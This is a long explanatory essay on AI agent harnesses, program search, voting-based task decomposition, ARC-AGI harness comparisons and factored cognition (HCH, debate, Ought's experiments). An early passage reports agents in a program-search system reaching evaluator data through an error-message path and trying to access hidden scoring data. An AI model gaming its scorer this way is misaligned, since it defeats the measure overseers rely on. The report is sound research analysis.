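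In this design, the model decides which program to build on and what to test, which the shell does in FunSearch. Peng and colleagues describe other systems from 2026 that have no separate evolutionary controller, only an agent that decides what to evaluate. They leave open how much of the evolutionary structure such agents need. The scorer stays outside the model in all these systems, because the search would otherwise have no independent measure of success.

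Agents with tools can also interfere with the scorer. In an early run, a candidate program found the evaluator's data through a file path shown in an error message. Peng and colleagues then restricted the error messages. Agents in the final runs still tried to reach hidden data, but an audit found that none had succeeded. The restrictions were software rules, and the researchers say that enforcing them properly would require isolating the programs from the rest of the computer.

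These attempts show that a hand-written objective protects a search only as long as the proposer can't get at the scorer. They don't show that the models had an aim of their own, since looking for more data is an ordinary way to improve a program. In AgenticEvolve the model's weights are fixed, so a successful trick would have affected only the programs the search kept. Training the model on its scores, as Surina and colleagues did, would also reward the tendency to look for such tricks.

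## How much the code around a general model adds

Most AI agents that people use at work have no exact scorer to guide a search. Someone asks for a repaired program or a set of slides, and a general language model does the job inside a harness, the code around the model. If engineers can make such an agent much better by changing only the harness, some of its competence may lie in code that people can read.

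### Planning, memory and checking

Some harnesses add further stages to the Codex loop, in which the model requests commands and the harness runs them. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, describe one for long everyday jobs, such as researching a topic on the web and turning the findings into a presentation:

1. The harness asks the model to split the request into at most six subtasks.
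2. For each subtask, the model works in a loop like the one in Codex, with tools for searching the web, running code, editing files and handling images.
3. The harness passes the answer and files from each subtask on to the next, and drops the detailed record of how the model got them. When a conversation has nearly filled the available space, the model summarizes the older part.
4. The model combines the results, and the harness then has it check the finished presentation against the original request.
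5. If the check finds a fault, the model repairs that part instead of starting again.

People chose the order of these stages, but the model does the planning, summarizing and checking. So a harness can have many stages but little competence of its own.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of removing two of the stages, using the language model GLM-5.2 on 104 tasks that another model graded from 0 to 1. With neither planning nor final checking, the system scored 0.771. Adding either stage raised the score to 0.804, and adding both raised it to 0.821 but increased the average time per task from 28 to 54 minutes. When they ran the full harness with five different models, scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.821, a spread about four times the gain from the two stages. They could not measure the memory stage this way, because without it the agent ran out of space or lost track of its work before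 finishing.

### One tool against a full product

Liu and Han (2026) compared three coding harnesses in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model one tool, a command line, and does not shorten conversations that grow too long. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add special file tools, lengthy standing instructions and automatic summaries. Claude Code sends about 20 times as much standing text with every step as mini-SWE-agent does.

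The researchers ran seven models in all three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with tests that check whether a repair works. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code's average success rate was 0.4 percentage points above mini-SWE-agent's. On 445 tasks, with four of the models, Claude Code led by 0.2 points.

They also ran the same model in the same harness twice, which few earlier studies had done. A typical rerun changed 13% of the hardest tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. The weakest model solved between 10 and 15 of the 45 tasks, depending on the harness and the run, and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved between 36 and 38.

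The choice of harness did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because it ended an attempt whenever a response reached the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than two points on the larger set. Costs differed more than success rates. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest.

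These results may not hold for much longer jobs. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts on the hard tasks ended because the conversation no longer fit in the model's context. Most of these attempts were on tasks the model also failed in the other harnesses, but a harness without memory would probably fail more often on work that lasts for days.

### Many models in many harnesses

Other comparisons have found larger differences between harnesses. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench*, in which five harnesses with the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some of the spread probably came from how well the researchers connected each harness. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, in which five harnesses with the same model differed by up to 4.9 points, while twelve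 models in the same harness differed by up to 16.8 points.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and harness on three sets of tasks. Both the ranking of the models and the best harness for each model changed from one set to another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models even within one benchmark. However, *Finding the Right Fit* counted only one run per task, and Liu and Han report that scores from ten reruns of an unchanged coding agent can differ by up to six points, so some of the reversals may be noise.

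The evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their harness is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When the pass mark was 0.8, stronger models' pass rates varied less across harnesses, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and this variation. When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16.

### Twenty-nine attempts at a puzzle

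In February 2026, a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle of this benchmark, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9% at about $39 per puzzle. The system collects up to 29 independent answers from three general models. The models produce some answers from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture of it, and some by writing programs. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then compare all the attempts and choose the two final answers that the benchmark allows.

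GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6%. Land gives no score for the third model, Gemini 3, on its own. The 54.0% he lists for Gemini 3 Pro is for the model running in a harness built by another developer, Poetiq.

The system therefore gained 20 points over the best of its models with a known score. In Land's data from the public puzzles, at least one attempt was correct on 144 of 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. Choosing the most common answers would have solved about 120, so the judges, which are themselves copies of a general model, added about eight. Most of the gain seems to come from asking strong models many times in different ways. Gideoni and colleagues had similarly found that automatic searches for agent scaffolds did not clearly beat a simple majority vote.

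Land found that his system solved fewer of the hardest puzzles as his hand-written instructions to the models became more detailed. He had told them to identify the objects first, then describe the transformation and then apply it. He did not run controlled ablations of the whole system because each run cost about $2,400. Better models soon overtook his system. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the same benchmark at a negligible cost per puzzle, as Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

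### One agent or several

Some harnesses run several agents at once, each a language model with its own conversation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google Research, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The agents worked independently in the first kind, debated in the second, took assignments from a coordinating agent in the third, and combined coordination with debate in the fourth. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget, so each team member could take fewer steps.

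| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | not given (57% better than single) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 35% worse than single |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parallel parts. One agent can read regulatory news, another can read a company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on the company's operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. The best team outperformed a single agent by 80.8%.

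The steps in Minecraft tasks depend on one another, and every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall from diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. The messages between them used up budget that the agents needed for thinking.

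Teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and arrangements. Extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in held-out results.

Kim and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about the claim that difficult work can't be split into narrow pieces. Their teams consist of general models, and in the best financial team a general model also divided up the work. The gain in finance shows that the task can be split, but not that narrow components could do the parts.

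### Two harnesses for the same games

A harness made a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the square of the ratio of the human's action count to the AI's, capped at 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, so a moderate gain in efficiency can raise the score a lot.

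In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, which *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, like the Codex harness, shortens long conversations. The table gives the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers.

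| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run in the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. This is odd if the gain comes from preserving private reasoning, since there should be little to preserve when reasoning is off. How the adapter handles the rest of the conversation may matter more, but ARC Prize did not report testing the two features separately.

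OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

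OpenAI concluded that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommended testing models with the settings that companies use in their products. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

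Both positions are reasonable, but comparisons with older models have to use the same harness. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37% in the official harness. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the two harnesses. In the official harness, six months of new models raised the best score by about 62 points, and switching Astra to the better harness added another 37.

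The better harness, the Provider Adapter, also made the system harder to inspect. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, whereas people can read the notes that the Standard harness carries from one move to the next.

### Did the shell supply the skill?

A harness can raise a model's score because people have built skill into it, or because it removes an obstacle that kept the model from using its own. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had supplied the skill in that harness, and it worked only for the game they knew. The Provider Adapter is a general way of keeping track of a conversation, so the skill at the games probably came from Astra.

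To tell whether a harness supplies skill or only removes an obstacle to using the model's own skill, researchers should run a strong and a weak model, each with and without the harness, on tasks that the harness's designers have never seen. The weak model should gain a lot too if the harness supplies the skill, but little if the harness only removes an obstacle, because a weak model has little skill to begin with. The weak model might also gain little because it can't operate a complicated harness, so the researchers should include a version that only manages memory. If that version produces most of the gain, the skill was in the model.

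Part of this experiment has been done. With similar context management, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra at least 96.7%, so most of that difference must come from the models. The two scores come from different sets of games. Using the same games would probably widen the gap, because Sol did better on the public games than on the hidden ones in the official harness. Testing GPT-5.5 in the Provider Adapter would be even more informative. Strands Agents, an open-source project, has a self-reported score of 99.95% with Opus 5 in its general-purpose harness, which also suggests that models other than Astra had skill that the official harness did not bring out.

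A similar gain for every model would be a sign that the harness supplies skill, while a gain for only some models suggests that it fixes a mismatch. The usual statistics can hide this distinction. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into the effects of the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and repeated runs. The interaction measures whether a harness suits some models better than others, but the paper's "harness share" combines it with the harness effect. Training can cause mismatches between a model and a harness. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

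Ablation is harder to interpret when the model writes some of the code around it. In a third harness, which let Astra run its own code, ARC Prize saw it build a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. People can read these programs, and removing them would probably lower the score, but the skill that produced them came from the learned core.

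## Long tasks split into small steps with voting

Engineers can also build a shell that splits a long job into steps so small that even a weak model nearly always gets each one right, with hand-written code to catch the rare mistakes. If this works for difficult jobs, the general learned component that Soares and Yudkowsky expect may be unnecessary.

Splitting a job this way addresses a known weakness of language models, called the compositionality gap. A model may correctly answer who composed the opera *Fidelio* and where Beethoven was born, yet give a wrong answer when asked where the composer of *Fidelio* was born. Longer chains of steps make this worse. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. *LongCoT* tests for this weakness with 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Leading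 models can handle each step separately, but a full solution takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of connected reasoning.

Splitting a task doesn't close the gap by itself. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that single agents do better than teams with the same thinking budget on questions that require linking several facts. In one kind of team, each agent has instructions to think only about its own step, and a final agent has instructions to combine the results without trying to solve the question. A mistake in one step is therefore unlikely to be noticed.

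### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that corrects errors at every step:

1. The shell gives the model the current state of the task and asks for one move and the state that results from it.
2. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts identical answers and stops when one of them is k votes ahead of every other.
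4. It passes the winning state on to the next step.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. For every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror sequence, with right and wrong exchanged, that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror. The chance that voting picks the right answer is therefore

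1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A task with s steps succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the per-step chance raised to the power s. The table gives the results for a million steps with p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps in a million | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically zero |
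| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 102 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead, k, makes errors about 99 times rarer, so k has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. For a 90% chance of success, k must be 2 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 5 for a billion. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so the total number of votes for a task of s steps grows in proportion to s·ln s, only a little faster than the task's length.

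This works only if each call covers a small part of the task. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves, the same model would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the shell would need several such successes to settle a single vote. By Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, the million-step task would cost about twice as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and more than 10,000 times as much with 1,000.

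### A million moves

They tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier tests asked a model to write the whole solution at once. Leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

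MAKER's prompts contained a strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. With two disks, the smallest disk goes from the first peg to the second, the larger disk goes to the third, and the smallest disk follows it.

To choose a model, the researchers measured how often several models got randomly chosen steps wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, had by far the lowest projected cost of the commercial models. Cognizant (2025), the technology company where most of the team works, reports that small models like this one gave the best reliability for the money.

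Using gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error. The model got about one short answer in 1,000 wrong, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and in this run they weren't. The first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than chance would predict. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning went wrong early and then kept contradicting itself. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these repeated mistakes, which seems to have mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

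Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it contain the same mistake. The model read one stack of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of that stack. But it wrote the resulting stack differently in these answers, so the shell counted them as separate. If they had matched, the shell would have added their votes together, and the right answer would have had a smaller lead.

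### Hard steps

On a hard step, where a model is wrong more often than right, voting makes the result worse if the wrong answers all agree. If p is 0.4, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but by the same formula, voting picks the right answer 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. This happens because voting favors whichever answer is most common. If the wrong answers were split evenly between two alternatives at 30% each, the right answer would be the most common and voting would still help.

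One hard step can ruin a task without much effect on the model's average accuracy. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate on 194 steps of a task and 40% accurate on the one remaining step. Its average accuracy is 99.6%. Putting that average into the formula with k = 3 gives a 99.999% chance that the task succeeds, but the true chance is 23%. Testing random steps beforehand may not reveal the problem either, because a sample of 10,000 steps from a million has about a 1% chance of including any particular step.

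In 2026, researchers found hard steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where n red and n blue checkers in a row, separated by an empty cell, have to change places. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left, either sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. With 13 checkers of each colour, the shortest solution takes just 195 moves.

As in MAKER, the prompts contained a full strategy, and each call made one move. But o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was wrong more than half the time on some steps once n reached 12. The researchers built LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) for such steps and compared it with single calls and with voting at k = 3. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

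| Model | n | One call per step | One call per step, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
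| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers a side but rarely or never with 13, 15 or 17, so length alone doesn't explain these failures. The model seems to have trouble with particular boards that come up in some sizes and not in others.

Most of o4-mini's mistakes came from carrying out a move rather than choosing one. On its two hardest steps with 13 checkers a side, it usually left out one red checker when copying a long row of them, so the new board was too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. A step can therefore be hard for a language model even though a programmer could do it with one line of code.

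### Getting past a hard step

LEAD first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, it uses the model to generate sequences of the next eight moves, some starting from the current board and some from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, counts the remaining sequences as votes on the disputed move, and accepts a move that is three votes ahead.

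Starting from different boards mattered most. With o4-mini and 13 checkers a side, the full method solved 76% of puzzles. It solved 28% without the moves beyond the disputed one, and none when it started only from the current board. Apparently, a mistake the model makes consistently from one board is less consistent when it reaches the same point from another.

LEAD also costs more than plain voting, and it can miss a hard step when the first answers all make the same mistake. This happened often with GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers on each side and with Qwen at 16, so the researchers raised the number of first answers to 70 in those two cases.

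Combining different models could also help, because their hard steps are mostly different. With 13 checkers a side, the models' errors were spread quite differently over the steps. If one model is right 40% of the time on a step, another is right 98% of the time, and each vote comes from one of the two at random, the average is 69%, which is high enough for voting to help. The right answer then wins 92% of the time with k = 3 and more than 99.9% with k = 10. The LEAD paper suggests combining models but does not report trying it. Combining them would not help with steps that are hard for all of them.

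Hand-written rules might be cheaper still. MAKER discarded any answer whose three pegs did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. LEAD compares its method with plain voting, without such a rule, and calls it unclear how far discarding suspicious answers would help against systematic errors. But the mistakes it shows on the hardest steps change the number of checkers, so a rule that counted checkers would catch these mistakes. If 40% of the answers to a step are right and the rest have the wrong number of checkers, such a rule leaves only right answers, and the step costs two and a half times as much. Programmers can write these rules because they can say exactly what a valid board looks like.

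### Execution and insight

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan (execution) from coming up with one (insight). To test execution alone, they gave every model call the strategy and fixed the step size in advance. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They also say that models usually suggest the same strategy when not given one, but this is probably recall, since the puzzle is famous.

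The results count against the idea that executing a long task requires a strong core. A small model, with a shell of vote-counting and formatting rules, followed a plan for a million steps. Checkers Jumping shows that success depends on the hardest step. Much stronger models failed within 200 moves, even when given the plan, because a few steps were hard and nothing in the shell caught the errors. Small models are enough if, on every step, they give the right answer more often than any single wrong one, or if the shell can recognise wrong answers.

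Voting is also a poor way to find new ideas. Suppose a model has a good idea once in 100 attempts and gives the same conventional answer the other 99 times. A vote with k = 3 would choose the good idea about one time in a million. A program search like FunSearch, which keeps whatever scores best, would have a 63% chance of finding it within 100 attempts. But FunSearch needs a scorer that can recognise the good idea, and much research has no such scorer.

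Meyerson and colleagues think that extreme decomposition could make AI safer. Each call sees only its own small step, and small models can do most of the work, so people could limit and audit what each part does. They also expect that the parts would find it harder to work together towards something harmful. However, copies of one model might share an aim, just as they share mistakes. The small models in MAKER are also safe partly because someone else had already worked out the plan. If a more capable model had to write it, that model would have the unknown-objective problem.

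Meyerson and colleagues also let the model split a problem itself, in a small experiment with gpt-4.1-mini. Some calls proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers about 95% of the time, better than a single call did. Schools teach a standard way to split a multiplication, though, so the model didn't have to invent one. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be split into such small steps, or would take too much computation to split.

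## Problems that need insight, split among many limited reasoners

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, people gave the small model its plan. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, limited reasoners can also come up with the plan. A large enough tree of people or models could then solve problems that none of them could solve alone, even if each works for a few minutes and sees only a small piece. Goldhaber and Evans add in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the pieces must be self-contained, so someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem should not need to know that the problem is about physics.

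The argument for a general core depends most on the claim that nobody can split the difficult steps into narrow pieces. If the hypothesis is true, that claim is false. Ought, a nonprofit research group, made testing the hypothesis its main project (Ought, 2018).

### Humans consulting HCH

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealized tree of this kind. He called it HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". It works like this:

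1. A person, Hugh, receives a question and a machine that answers questions.
2. Hugh can answer straight away, or he can first put smaller questions to the machine.
3. The machine answers each of these exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine.
4. Each of those imagined Hughs can therefore ask smaller questions too, and so on, until the questions are so easy that a Hugh answers without asking anything.

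Most versions also limit how long each Hugh can think. If each one works for ten minutes and asks five questions, a tree that goes ten levels down contains about 12 million Hughs and 230 years of thinking.

Nobody could hire that many people, so Christiano proposed training a model to imitate them. Beth Barnes, who worked with him, described the procedure in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Engineers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then solves larger tasks by handing parts of them to that model, and engineers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. After enough rounds, one model imitates the entire tree. This would remove the need to hire so many people, but the tree's competence would end up inside a single learned core.

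### A game and a textbook exercise

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Hugh knows only the rules and must work out whether the player to move can force a win with five counters. He could leave his opponent four or three, so he asks one copy of himself about a pile of four and another about a pile of three. The copy with three asks about piles of two and one. The player to move wins both by taking everything, so a player facing three counters loses. Hugh can therefore win by taking two counters and leaving three. The whole tree has nine Hughs, and none of them needs a new idea.

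With 30 counters, the same method takes about 1.7 million Hughs, or only 30 if they can look up answers other copies have already found. Someone who notices that every multiple of three is a loss can answer at once without help.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a general version of this. Imagine Hugh as a computer whose working time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, he can solve the problems in the class P. With a tree of copies, he can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with memory limited in the same way, however long they take. PSPACE includes perfect play in many games with a limited number of moves, and most researchers believe it is much larger than P.

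A proposal called debate covers the same class of problems by following a single path through the tree. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person judges. If one debater claims that the first player loses with 30 counters, the two can play the game, and the judge only has to see who takes the last counter. A debater who knows about multiples of three will win, although the judge never learns the rule. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe an extension of debate that covers a still larger class, which includes problems whose answers may have exponentially long proofs.

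The tree may have to be exponentially large, and these results assume that its workers never make mistakes. Debate avoids the large tree by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources. Both schemes also work only if a person can follow an argument for the right answer step by step.

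Now suppose Hugh has to prove, as an exercise from an algebra textbook, that every group with 15 elements is cyclic. A group is a set in which any two elements can be combined by a rule that obeys a few laws. It is cyclic if combining one element with itself repeatedly produces all the others. A student who has read the earlier chapters can prove the result in a few lines with Sylow's theorems, which restrict what smaller groups a group can contain.

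Hugh hasn't read the book, and neither have his copies. He can ask which facts about groups might help, but a copy would have to discover such a fact, see why it matters and explain it in a message that Hugh can understand in the minutes he has left. In principle, the problem could be split by having a tree of copies check every way to fill in a combination table for 15 elements, but there are 15^225 ways, more than 10^264, so no real tree could finish. In a feasible tree, Hugh or one of his copies would have to invent useful concepts, and it is unclear what smaller questions would lead to them.

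### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky put a similar objection to Christiano in 2018, in a summary that MIRI published with Christiano's replies. He imagined agents that each run for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that explains it well enough for engineers to use, whereas people can picture an ordinary second derivative as acceleration.

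Yudkowsky ruled out in advance the answer that a big enough group could run an advanced AI by hand. People could do this, since they can carry out the steps of any computer program without understanding it, but the competence would then be in the program, which somebody would have had to create first.

Christiano agreed that a tree can do no better than one person who thinks for as long as they like. But he believed that people with little time each would still eventually converge on good enough answers. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he proposed looking for simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions and testing those. Yudkowsky was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

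They disagree most about what members of the tree can pass to each other. One person with unlimited time builds up concepts over years, but in a tree each concept has to fit in a message that the next person can absorb in a day. If a gifted beginner needs months to learn calculus, no message can teach it in time, and the tree has to find a way around every step that needs calculus. The tree might succeed eventually, but Christiano also said that an approach even ten times slower than its competitors would almost certainly fail. He is therefore relying on training to compress the tree.

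Yudkowsky also contrasted HCH with AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model for his scheme. AlphaGo's search improves its network because the rules of Go determine who has won. A network that only refined its own evaluations of Go positions would stop improving once those evaluations settled. HCH has no such rules, so it can only reach conclusions that its members' judgement would eventually lead them to.

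### Tests with people

Goldhaber and Evans ran their relay from September to November 2018, with 103 volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before passing them to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

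The longest chain had 41 players and almost seven hours of work, and probably failed because of one wrong line of code. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. The same person made the most progress on self-contained jobs, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

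This failure is only partly evidence against splitting problems among people. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got less time than one person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans add that experienced teams might have found better ways to divide the work. A relay also differs from a tree, because people in a relay work on the same problem in turn instead of each getting a separate question.

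By October 2019, Ought (2019) had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. A tree that can't find a solution might still be able to check one. Ought (2020) tested this on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then defended the claim with quotations, directly or through subclaims, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut it. Other people judged each step without seeing the rest, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

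| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, judged in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the pass marks afterwards, separately for each row. With two other settings, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not say whether the extra level of subclaims had helped.

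In one case, an expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, quoting phrases from the review that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the full review made this fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered, so the second expert could hardly refute the claim with a short quotation, and the judges could not see the mistake without reading the whole review.

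Rohin Shah, who helped formalize goal misgeneralization, thinks that tests with few participants provide little evidence about the hypothesis. He does not expect a small group to solve a hard textbook exercise by splitting it, and doubts that Ought did either. He thinks success would need much larger trees, with software to do some of the splitting or to store answers for reuse, as in the game with 30 counters. He also thinks Ought chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would refute the hypothesis. Ought's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had acknowledged that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research.

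Shah's defence is fair, but it means that Ought's failures and modest successes are both weak evidence about whether splitting works. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that larger trees would do much better, because real institutions also struggle to divide up hard problems.

### Trees of language models

Language models remove the limit on the number of reasoners, since one program can call a model a million times. In 2019, Ought used GPT-2 to split questions such as "Which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" into parts. The program searched Google for each part, combined the answers and got about 30% of the questions right.

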